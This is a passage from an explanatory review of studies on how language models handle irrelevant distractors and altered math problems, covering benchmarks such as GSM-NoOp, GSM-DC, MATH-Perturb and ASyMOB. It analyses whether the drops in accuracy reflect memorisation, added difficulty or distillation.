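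A sensible reader might use the added number too, because school problems rarely include pointless figures and people rarely mention a condition they want the listener to ignore. This reasoning can hardly justify subtracting the small kiwis, but other GSM-NoOp problems are less clear. In one, a café sells sourdough loaves at $9 and muffins at $3, and the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini removed the donated items first and answered $39, which is reasonable if the speaker wants to compare what is left.

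A third problem is somewhere in between. Liam's school supplies cost $291, and the solver has to work out what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This is a mistake because the problem is about what he should pay "now", although "assuming" usually introduces information the solver is supposed to use.

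*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found that removing doubtful items shrank the drop in accuracy, which supports the objection for 2026 frontier models. The small models of 2024 may also have failed on the clear items.

In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues preceded each test problem with eight other GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the extra clause. If the models had failed only because it was unclear whether to use the extra clause, these examples should have helped. Llama-3-8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to fully explain these two models' failures, unless they were too weak to learn from the examples that such clauses should be ignored.

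### Distractors that cannot affect the answer

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, GSM-DC, that removes the ambiguity by generating problems from a graph of quantities. Their program first fixes the chain of calculations that leads to the answer, then adds quantities that no step in the chain depends on.

In one GSM-DC problem, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. Arts Campus therefore has 4 × (3 + 1) = 16 Meat Markets. GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5, to avoid large numbers, so the recorded answer is 1. The problem also includes two irrelevant statements, that Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets and that the number of Seafood Supermarkets on Arts Campus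 is the sum of three other quantities.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. Their main measure, step accuracy, requires every equation in the solution to be correct. On five-step problems, two leading models of early 2025 each lost 24 points as the number of distractors rose from one to fifteen. xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Yang and colleagues call GPT-4.1's decline steeper, and it lost a larger share of its score (92%, against 56% for Grok-3-Beta).

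Irrelevant information reduced the accuracy of final answers less than the accuracy of steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the worked examples in the prompt, from which the models learned a strict format. The difference may also arise because a model can calculate an irrelevant quantity and then leave it out of the answer, and because a blind guess among the five possible remainders is right one time in five.

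Yang and colleagues also report that distractors do more harm in longer problems. They describe the error rate as proportional to mᵟ, where m is the number of distractors, and for Grok-3-Beta they give an exponent δ of about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The second value cannot describe step accuracy, because going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or 3.8, raising it from 57% to over 200%. The actual rise to 81% corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13.

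GSM-DC shows that even strong models can lose accuracy when the added information is plainly irrelevant. It doesn't separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of length, because shuffling fifteen more statements among the others also makes the useful ones harder to find. Neither GSM-DC nor GSM-NoOp includes a student model trained on reasoning traces.

### A student, its teacher and a fact about cats

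Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model distilled from it. They first searched automatically for misleading additions. GPT-4o made up to 20 attempts to alter each of 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper model from the same family, had solved. The changes led V3 to a wrong answer on 574 problems, and 114 of those altered problems also led R1 to a wrong answer.

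Rajeev and colleagues read those 114 problems and found that only about 60% still meant the same as the originals. An automatic check designed to catch changes in meaning had missed the rest. Without human review, a benchmark made this way would have marked many of R1's answers wrong only because the answer key was outdated.

Rajeev and colleagues took three sentences from the valid cases that can follow any problem. They are advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. The researchers added each sentence to 225 problems from nine sources, ranging from school exercises to olympiads. The table gives the error rates and, for single sentences, the factor by which errors increased. It assumes that the paper reports the sentences in the order it introduces them.

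| Model | Errors without a sentence | Savings advice | Cats | Suggested answer | Misled by any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5% | × 1.7 | × 1.0 | × 2.0 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | about 2.8% | × 1.94 | × 1.24 | × 1.24 | 8.0% |

The student's starting rate is its 8.0% divided by the reported factor of 2.83. On this evidence, the sentence about cats had no effect on R1 and little on the student, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The abstract also puts the combined increase at more than 300%, and The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeated this as "300 percent more errors", but a tripling is an increase of 200%. These figures are from the first version of the paper, published in March 2025, which Rajeev and colleagues revised that July.

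The tripling itself is doubtful. A model counts as misled if any of the three sentences leads to an error, which gives it three chances to fail. If the starting rate is the chance of an error on one attempt, a model that ignored the sentences completely, and whose errors were independent, would fail at least once in three attempts with probability

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4% for R1, and 1 − (1 − 0.028)³ = 8.2% for the student.

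These are almost exactly the reported rates. Real errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, though, so three attempts at the unaltered problem would probably produce somewhat fewer failures than this. The added sentences may therefore have done some harm. As with strict scores, the missing control is repeated attempts at the unaltered problem.

The results for single sentences avoid this difficulty. On average, adding a sentence raised R1's error rate by 57% and the student's by 47%, but the student's rose more in percentage points, by about 1.3 compared with 0.9 for R1. Rajeev and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made the student less robust, but the student already made nearly twice as many errors as its teacher without any distractor. Even the combined rates of 4.5% and 8.0% amount to only about ten and eighteen problems out of 225.

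### Using the number, losing the thread, running out of tokens

A wrong answer after a distractor can come from at least three failures, and the examples that Rajeev and colleagues give from DeepSeek-V3 illustrate two of them. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and takes ten months to recover the cost, so her monthly revenue must be 25,000/10 + 1,500 = $4,000. When the advice about saving 20% was added, the model answered $4,625. That would be right if Kim set aside a fifth of her profit and repaid the cost from the rest, because 2,500/0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625. The model used the irrelevant number in a sensible way, since the advice begins with "Remember" and a reader could take it as an instruction. Of the added sentences, this one also affected the student model most.

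An irrelevant sentence about cats followed a question about twelve coin flips, where the first two are heads and the solver must find the probability of at least ten heads in all. At least eight of the remaining ten flips must be heads, which can happen in 56 of 1,024 ways, so the probability is 7/128. The model answered 7/32, which is 56/256, as if only eight flips remained. The added sentence contains no number to use and nothing else that suggests this answer. The model made a mistake in its own calculation, and without repeated attempts it is impossible to tell whether the sentence about cats contributed to the error.

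In the printed example with a suggested answer of 175, the model's reply changes from 171.43 to 160, which is the correct solution. The two values may be in the wrong order, since 171.43 is closer to 175.

Researchers can distinguish these failures with fairly little work. For most distractors that contain a number, they can work out in advance what answer a model would give if it used that number, such as 185 kiwis, and then count how many wrong answers match. They can use distractors without numbers to test whether extra text alone makes a model lose track of the problem. To detect the third failure, running out of tokens, they need to record the length of each response.

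Rajeev and colleagues measured response length. The table shows how often a model's response exceeded a given multiple of its original length after a sentence was added to the problem. The two OpenAI models were among the strongest reasoning models of early 2025.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
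| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

The student stands out much more in response length than in error rate. When distractors were added, its responses were three times as likely as its teacher's to grow to more than four times their original length. But length also varies between responses to the same unaltered problem, more for some models than for others, so the student may simply be more erratic with or without distractors. Either way, it is more likely to hit a tight token limit.

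### Small models on Bangla word problems

A tight limit complicates an otherwise careful test by Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *DAGGER*. They added distractors to 1,250 school problems in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, and tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They used three kinds of distractor, which the kiwi problem can illustrate:

- a quantity that belongs to someone or something else, such as 30 kiwis picked by Oliver's sister
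- a different property of the same objects, such as the weight of each kiwi
- an event with no effect, such as Oliver planning to give away 12 kiwis and then changing his mind

GPT-4.1 and a native Bangla speaker checked that the additions didn't change the answers, and 3,685 of the 3,750 new problems passed. The check is limited because it had only one human reviewer. The problems contain 2.7 distractors on average, so the test is harsher than GSM-NoOp. The first kind of distractor caused the most errors, with error rates between 46% and 94% depending on the type of model.

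The table shows results for five of the models on the larger problem set. It omits Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B because the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which scores belong to which model.

| Model | Original | With distractors | Points lost | Share lost | Tokens, original | Tokens, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.7% | 13.0% | 40.7 | 76% | 336 | 710 |
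| Gemma 3 4B | 60.7% | 28.8% | 31.9 | 53% | 587 | 743 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3% | 48.7% | 23.6 | 33% | 518 | 612 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | 63.1% | 15.1 | 19% | 1,767 | 3,522 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 66.9% | 14.2 | 18% | 1,802 | 3,534 |

The two Qwen3 models, which write long reasoning traces before they answer, lost the least accuracy even though both are smaller than Gemma 3 12B. They are partly distilled, which makes them the closest to student models in this experiment, so the result doesn't fit the idea that distillation makes small models especially easy to distract. But Alibaba's newer and more extensive training may explain the result, and the experiment includes no frontier model that was also tested on the original problems.

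The Qwen3 models may be more robust than these scores suggest. Al Nazi and colleagues limited their responses to 7,168 tokens, and distractors roughly doubled the average length. Suppose that all of Qwen3-8B's extra tokens came from responses that ran on until they reached the limit, while the others stayed the same length. The share of responses cut off would then be

(3,534 − 1,802) / (7,168 − 1,802) = 32%.

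This is an extreme case, but it is more than twice the 14-point drop in accuracy. Truncation could explain much of the drop or very little of it, because average lengths don't show how many responses reached the limit.

### Making the model choose what is relevant

Al Nazi and colleagues also tried a fix called DAGGER, which has the model write out a math problem as a list of quantities and operations and mark each one as relevant or as a distractor. A program then works backwards from the final result, calculating only what that result depends on. With this format and no extra training, Gemma 3 12B lost 13.1 points when distractors were added, compared with 23.6 when it reasoned in ordinary sentences.

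Marking each quantity as relevant or irrelevant seems to help. Al Nazi and colleagues trained one version of the model with these marks and one without. On the original problems, the two scored nearly the same, at 76.8% and 76.2%. On problems with distractors, the version trained with marks scored 65.4% and the other 60.4%. Marking made much difference only when there was irrelevant information, which suggests that the models didn't fail because they couldn't do the mathematics.

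This experiment also compares the same base model before and after distillation. The teacher, GPT-4.1, wrote the lists for about 3,000 training problems. After fine-tuning, distractors reduced accuracy by a smaller proportion in all four comparisons (two model sizes on two sets of problems). On the larger set, this reduction shrank from 45% to 35% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 18% to 15% for the 12-billion-parameter model. Some of the improvement may come from learning to write the lists correctly. The lists are also short and rigid, unlike the traces used to train DeepSeek's students, so the result shows only that learning from a teacher need not make a model more distractible.

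### Training with distractors

Training data usually consist of clean problems, so one remedy is to add distractors. Yang and colleagues did this with GSM-DC and found that training on heavily distracting problems improved accuracy across different numbers of distractors, even on problems unlike those in the training set. But the effect can be modest. *Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant numbers reduced accuracy by about 26% on average, and that fine-tuning Qwen-2 and Mistral models on such problems recovered about 8%.

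Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, had a model write its own distractions during reinforcement learning. The model first attempts a problem several times as it stands. It then writes misleading hints for the same problem and attempts it again with each hint. The reward for a hint is

success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint.

A hint that lowers the success rate from 90% to 40% receives a reward of 0.5. If the model solves the plain problem only 10% of the time, no hint can receive more than 0.1, so the training favours hints that make the model fail problems it can otherwise solve. The same model is also rewarded as usual for correct answers, with and without hints, so it learns to solve problems despite the hints it writes.

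Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 10.2, 9.1 and 7.2 points on seven mathematics tests, for models ranging from 4 to 30 billion parameters. These are gains in overall accuracy, so they don't show how much less distractible the models became. Hints written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points, so frontier models were still vulnerable in May 2026. However, the hints are designed to suggest a wrong approach. Resisting them is a different skill from ignoring irrelevant details, and a model may reasonably give some weight to a user's hint.

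### Recall or poor selection

Failures with distractors are evidence against the simplest kinds of recall, although they are often cited as evidence that models recall solutions instead of reasoning. A remembered answer or method would still give the correct total of 190 kiwis, so a model that answers 185 has at least taken the irrelevant clause into account.

A phrase, rather than the whole problem, could still trigger recall of a method. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models subtract the small kiwis because similar phrases in their training data called for subtraction. This is hard to distinguish from a general habit of using every number, which works well on ordinary school problems and could come from any training set in which nearly every number matters. Rewording the phrase would help separate the two explanations. If a model subtracts the kiwis when "five of them were a bit smaller"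 but not when "Sunday's crop included five small ones", the wording is the trigger. If it subtracts them in both cases, the broader habit is more likely.

Another experiment with GSM-NoOp comes close to a direct test of recall. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, with different numbers and no distractor, so that copying their steps would give the right answer. Several models still failed about as often as before. Some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems did much better, possibly because they followed the examples more closely and this protected them from the distractor.

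## Harder variants that defeat the known method

Changing a problem's numbers or wording, or adding distractors, leaves the original method valid, so a model that applies a remembered technique without checking that it fits can still answer correctly. A hard variant, where that technique fails, should expose the habit. But such edits also tend to make the problem harder, so a model with no memory of the original would score lower too. The main question about these tests is how much of the drop in score comes from misapplying a remembered technique and how much from the added difficulty.

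### The design of MATH-Perturb

MATH-Perturb, the source of the round-table problem, pairs each hard variant with a simple one. Huang and colleagues recruited twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds to edit level-5 problems, the hardest in MATH. For each problem, the students wrote a simple variant that the original method still solves and a hard variant that it does not. They changed as little text as possible and made sure that both variants had a different answer from the original, so a remembered answer is always wrong. After quality checks, 279 problems remained, 164 from MATH's training split and 115 from its test split.

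One original asks for all whole numbers n with ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. If n is even, the left side is 0. If n = 2m + 1, it equals m, so m = 2 and n = 5. The hard variant changes the equation to ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2 and asks for the smallest solution. Splitting numbers into odd and even no longer helps, and the solver has to consider remainders after division by 3:

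- If n = 3k, the left side is 0.
- If n = 3k + 1, it is ⌊2k/3 + 1/9⌋, which equals 2 for k = 3 and k = 4, giving n = 10 and n = 13.
- If n = 3k + 2, it is ⌊4k/3 + 4/9⌋, which jumps from 1 to 3 and never equals 2.

The answer is 10. A solver who understood why the odd-even split worked could extend it to remainders, so only the literal form of the known method fails here. In other edits, the annotators went further by raising the degree of polynomials, removing symmetries, or making numbers so large that listing every case became impractical. Huang and colleagues did not let the models run code, because a short search program would have solved many of the problems.

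| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Simple to hard, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | −16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | −19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | −24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | −21.5 |
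| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | −1.8 |

The first four were among the leading models of 2024. In their abstract, which they kept for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huang and colleagues report drops of 16.49% for o1-mini and 12.9% for Gemini, which are the differences in percentage points between the simple and hard edits. Comparing the two edits is fairer than comparing the hard edits with the originals, because both edits were new to the models. The smaller models lost more points than o1-mini, except MetaMath, whose score on the simple edits was already low. But the ranking depends on the measure, since o1-mini had a larger change in log-odds than the Qwen model.

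### Problems from the training split

Developers commonly train on MATH's training split, which comes with worked solutions, and hold back the test split. If a model has learned the particular training problems, even simple edits to them should lower its score, while similar edits to the test problems should leave its score about the same.

| Model | Training split, original | Training split, simple edit | Test split, original | Test split, simple edit |
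|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 42.7% | 35.4% | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 51.2% | 44.5% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.1% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 53.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath, an early distilled model, is the clearest case of a score that depended heavily on having seen the problems. It solved 53 of the 164 training problems but only 12 of their simple edits. On the 115 test problems, it solved 6 of the originals and 9 of the simple edits. Its developers had GPT-3.5 rewrite problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and write solutions to them, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the results.

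However, only 13 of MetaMath's 258 wrong answers to the simple edits, across both splits, matched the answer to the original problem. The model solved 41 fewer training problems after the edit, so even if all 13 matches came from the training split, they would account for less than a third of the loss. More often, the model seems to have learned a solution well enough to reproduce it but not well enough to redo it with other numbers.

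The brittleness probably comes from how often these problems appeared in a model's training data, not from a teacher's involvement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-3.5's rewriting gave MetaMath several versions of each problem. A student trained on a wide range of other problems would have less chance to memorise these.

### The evidence for method recall

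Huang and colleagues inspected 20 wrong solutions to the hard variants and classed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's as memorisation. If they inspected 20 for each model, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 22% to 61% for o1-mini and 11% to 47% for Claude, so the two models' rates may not differ.

At the central estimate of 40%, memorisation as Huang and colleagues define it would account for at most about half of o1-mini's drop. The model failed 56 hard variants for which it had solved an easier version, and 40% of these is about 22 problems. Its score fell by 44 problems between the originals and the hard variants.

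Huang and colleagues also define memorisation broadly. On the variant with division by 9, o1-mini answered correctly in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five it found the two solutions, 10 and 13, and reported both, although the question asked for the smaller. Huang and colleagues call this memorising the desired outcome, because the original question asked for all values. But the model had worked out the new method correctly and gone wrong only in the last line. The error may have come from memorising the original question or from missing one word in the new one. Claude's answer of 1/12 to the ordered round-table problem is closer to method recall, though an error of logic would also explain it.

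Counting wrong answers that match the original problem's answer is a firmer but narrower measure. These matches made up 15% of o1-mini's errors on hard variants and 16% of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's, compared with 7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The strong models have higher shares because they make fewer errors of other kinds. All 18 models gave between 5 and 18 such answers, with o1-mini at 9 and Llama at 18. Small models failed far more variants than large ones but did not give the original answer many times more often.

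### Showing a model the original solution

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the edited problem. This simulates perfect memory of the original, so a model that blindly copies methods should do worse on the hard variant.

Seeing the original problem's solution helped greatly on simple edits, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. The effects on the hard variants were mixed. o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously missed but missed 24 it had previously solved, so its score did not change. Claude gained 57 and lost 27. Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to useful mathematics in the original solution and the losses to its misleading method.

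Like strict scores, the losses should be checked against repeated attempts at the unchanged prompt. Inconsistency alone would produce equal numbers of gains and losses on average, and o1-mini's 24 gains and 24 losses are consistent with that. Misleading examples may still have caused some of the losses.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the original example with a random solved problem from the same branch of mathematics. On the hard variants, 14 of 15 models scored lower with the random example than with the original. Claude, for instance, scored 40.9% instead of 49.5%. A closely related solution was thus more useful than an unrelated one, even though its method was wrong.

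Huang and colleagues conjecture from the misleading effect that naive fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems will make models worse at hard variants. If true, this would apply directly to distilled models. The experiment gives the conjecture little support, because seeing the original solution did no net harm to most models, and the effect of reading one example is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands.

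### Results for later small models

None of the 18 models in MATH-Perturb was trained on long reasoning traces the way DeepSeek's distilled models were. The closest later results come from Zhang and colleagues, who used the benchmark to test their method of training models with misleading hints.

| Model (2026 test) | Simple edit | Hard edit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 93.9% | 73.9% | −20.0 |
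| The same model after training with InT | 94.8% | 76.1% | −18.7 |
| The same model after training with SAGE | 95.7% | 76.3% | −19.4 |
| The same model after Seirênes training | 97.4% | 79.1% | −18.3 |

InT and SAGE are reinforcement-learning methods that give a model guidance during training. Every score on simple edits matches a whole number of problems out of 115, so Zhang and colleagues probably used only the test split. On that split, o1-mini had scored 97.4% on simple edits and 77.4% on hard ones, also a difference of 20 points. A model with 4 billion parameters therefore dropped no more points than o1-mini, one of the leading reasoning models of late 2024.

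Alibaba released this version of Qwen3-4B in August 2025, six months after MATH-Perturb appeared, and may have trained it on the benchmark or on similar problems. It is also at most partly distilled. The result shows that a small model can avoid a large drop in accuracy on hard variants, but it doesn't show how a student trained only on a teacher's traces would do. The extra training raised both scores but barely narrowed the gap between them, so it seems to have improved the model's general mathematical ability more than its ability to notice that a method no longer works.

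### Problems rewritten by a language model

Human annotators have to guess which edits will make a problem harder. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to make problems harder for other language models. They gave 2,000 difficult questions to 35 models and estimated each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For this they used the Rasch model from educational testing, whose formula, ability minus difficulty, also underlies the log-odds measure. They then trained a small network to judge from the text which of two questions is harder. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to rewrite questions, with separate rewards for added difficulty and correctness. The difficulty reward is the network's probability that the rewrite is harder than the original, minus the probability of the reverse. GPT-5-mini judged correctness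 during training, and GPT-5 and human annotators checked the final versions of 40 AMC problems from 2023 and 30 AIME problems from 2024.

The abstract reports an average relative drop of 21.73% across 26 models, but the results list only 23, whose drops average about 24%. Weak models with very few right answers dominate both averages. Llama 4 Scout had the largest relative drop on the AIME problems, 88.9%, falling from nine right answers to one. On average, the models solved 14.4 of the 30 original problems and 11.6 of the rewritten ones. GPT-5 went from 28 to 26, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 27, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 5 to 1. Li and colleagues counted one attempt per problem, and none of the models was distilled from R1.

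Some rewrites alter only the wording, the numbers or irrelevant details, changes that Li and colleagues call surface strategies. Others add steps, change a condition or require a different quantity, and the largest group, 44.3%, combines both kinds. A rewrite can also make the mathematics easier, as in one published example from a training set that they made with the same model. In the original problem, the solver must find how many times one must pick ten marbles from a bag of 100, with replacement, to have a 95% chance of seeing them all. The rewrite raises the chance to 99% but specifies which approximation and which bound to use, so a solver who follows the instructions has an easier task. After n picks, the expected number of unseen marbles is about 100e^(−0.1n). Setting this to 0.01 gives n = 92.1, so the answer is 93.

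Li and colleagues argue that added difficulty does not explain the drops. They took the rewrites with only surface changes, which they assume are as hard for people as the originals, and counted how often a model's answer changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. McNemar's test of whether the split was more uneven than chance would produce gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so the models clearly did worse on these rewrites. The conclusion about difficulty is less secure, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder and nobody measured how hard people found the rewrites. With so few problems, they presumably pooled many models' answers to the same rewrites, and the test treats those answers as independent.

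RIDE measures a question's difficulty by how often models fail it, so its estimate cannot separate brittleness from difficulty. The estimate rises whether a model fails because it recalls the wrong method or because the algebra is long.

### Altered formulas

An edit can also add symbols to a formula without changing the technique needed to solve it. In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) built 35,368 university-level problems from 100 originals. The problems cover integrals, limits, series, differential equations and hypergeometric functions, and contain almost no ordinary text. One accepted edit changes the integral of x²eˣ to the integral of x²e^(Fx), which can still be solved by integration by parts. Shalyt and colleagues rejected edits such as replacing the exponent 2 with 2B, because these require additional techniques. The accepted variants are not hard by MATH-Perturb's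 standard, but they are useful for judging how much extra work alone can lower a score.

Average accuracy fell from 74.6% on the seeds to 46.8% on the whole set. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 94% to 78.3%, DeepSeek-V3 from 78% to 45.4%, and Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, from 50% to 12.0%. Shalyt and colleagues see a leap in robustness among the strongest models, because R1 kept 83% of its original score while V3 kept 58%. In log-odds, however, the two DeepSeek models fell by almost the same amount, 1.47 for R1 and 1.45 for V3.

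Shalyt and colleagues also tested a control that other benchmarks lack: SymPy, a conventional algebra program that applies fixed rules and has no memory of training problems. SymPy solved all 100 seeds but only 39.2% of the full set. Part of that fall is due to selection, since the researchers had used algebra software to validate the seeds. Even so, SymPy lost more of its score than most of the language models did, which shows that a large drop is possible without any recall.

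Some edits deliberately add work by replacing a symbol with an expression that equals 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). The models could simplify each of these expressions alone, but a problem may contain several. A model that simplifies one correctly 95% of the time will get five right only 77% of the time.

The mildest edit is harder to explain in this way. It inserts the number 1 wherever a symbol could go, which changes nothing mathematically and lengthens some formulas by only 3% to 4%, yet in some cases it reduced accuracy by half or more. Shalyt and colleagues then put the seed problem and its answer in the prompt for three models. On this mildest edit, accuracy rose by 2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27% for GPT-4o and 43.5% for NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B. On edits with three-digit numbers or three symbols, the gains were only 2%, 5.1% and 6.8%, respectively. Knowing the original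 answer thus helped GPT-4o and Nemotron much more when the edited problem had the same answer.

### Elementary problems with one condition changed

If hard variants cause errors mainly because they are harder, variants no harder than the originals should cause few errors. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with puzzles and school problems in Chinese. Seventeen annotators collected simple problems from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the solution became completely different. They produced 158 pairs of text problems and some pairs based on images.

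In one original problem, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver must find when they meet. The answer is 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the variant, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet and no calculation is needed.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Points lost | Share lost | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 63.8 | 74% | 3.08 |
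| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.0% | 24.9% | 61.0 | 71% | 2.91 |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 56.2 | 65% | 2.68 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.4% | 22.5% | 48.9 | 68% | 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 66.2% | 18.9% | 47.3 | 72% | 2.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.3% | 13.2% | 22.2 | 63% | 1.28 |

GPT-4o graded the answers, and each score is an average over five attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a frontier model in early 2025, lost more than both small Qwen models on all three measures. Long reasoning made little difference on the variants, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with it and 26.8% without it.

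The models may have taken the changed words for typing errors and answered the question they thought the user meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that each problem was correct and that they should follow its literal wording. Scores on the changed problems rose from 29.9% to 41.0% for o1 and from 26.6% to 37.2% for GPT-4.5, but only from 22.7% to 26.3% for R1. Guessing the user's intention therefore explains some of the errors, though how many varies by model. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%.

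The models tend to treat every problem as solvable, but this weakness cannot account for most of the drop in their scores. No solution exists for 32 of the text variants, and o1 recognised this in 13.8% of attempts and R1 in 3.1%. On the remaining 126 variants, o1 still scored only about 34% and R1 about 28%.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recite solutions instead of reasoning. This explanation is more convincing here than for MATH-Perturb, because greater mathematical difficulty is unlikely to have caused the errors. But the variants are deliberately trick questions, and people fall for those too. It is hard to say how unusual the models' errors are without scores from people who were not warned about the tricks.

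The results suggest that method recall is not limited to small or distilled models. R1, the teacher of DeepSeek's distilled models, was among the worst affected. A student that imitates R1's traces could easily pick up the habit of treating a trick question as the ordinary version. Yan and colleagues did not test any of R1's students, so it is unknown whether distillation weakens, preserves or strengthens the habit.

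### Separating difficulty from recall

MATH-Perturb has no control problem that is unfamiliar but exactly as difficult as the hard variant. The lamp problem is such a control for the ordered round-table problem, because it has the same mathematics in a different setting. A complete test would also put the original problem in a new setting, because a new setting may itself be harder to read.

| | Familiar setting | Unfamiliar twin |
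|---|---|---|
| Known method works | Three people at a table sit consecutively (score a) | Three lamps in a ring are consecutive (score a′) |
| Known method fails | The second presenter sits between the other two (score b) | The second lamp to light is between the other two (score b′) |

The drop from the original to the hard variant then splits into three parts:

a − b = (a − a′) + (a′ − b′) + (b′ − b).

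The drop in accuracy from the original problems to the hard variants combines the lost benefit of knowing the original problem, the added difficulty, and interference, which is the loss that occurs because the variant resembles something familiar. Suppose a model solves 90% of the originals, 80% of their twins, 60% of the hard twins and 45% of the hard variants. Its drop of 45 points consists of 10 from familiarity, 20 from difficulty and 15 from interference. Only interference is evidence that the model applied a remembered method where it did not fit. If the model solved 60% of the hard variants instead of 45%, the drop would still be 30 points, but none of it would come from interference.

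The twins must be new, and researchers would need to check with people who know neither setting that both are equally hard. Difficulty estimates from language models cannot replace this check if those models have memorized the same problems. If the lamp problem resembles some other stock problem that a model has memorized, the model's score on that twin will also reflect memorization.

Hao and colleagues removed much of the added difficulty by looking only at Putnam rewrites rated as hard as their originals, but they could not distinguish the benefit of familiarity from interference. Each problem in MATH², an earlier benchmark, combines two skills from MATH. These problems are new and difficult, but Huang and colleagues point out that they have no matching originals.

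MATH-Perturb contains a rough version of the comparison, because its hard variants come from both training and test problems. If familiarity with a problem interferes with solving its variant, models should do worse on variants of the problems they trained on. Five small models (MetaMath, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeekMath, NuminaMath and Mistral's Mathstral) averaged 43% on the original training problems and 24% on the original test problems. On the hard variants, they averaged 13% for the training split and 11% for the test split.

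Familiarity raised scores on the originals by about 19 points and did not visibly lower them on the variants. The two splits seem similarly difficult, since o1-mini scored about the same on both. But the five models solved so few hard variants that interference would be hard to detect, and a technique learned from thousands of different problems could mislead a model equally on both splits. A stronger student model with mid-range scores and a known list of training problems would allow a much better test.

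## New competitions and leaked test problems

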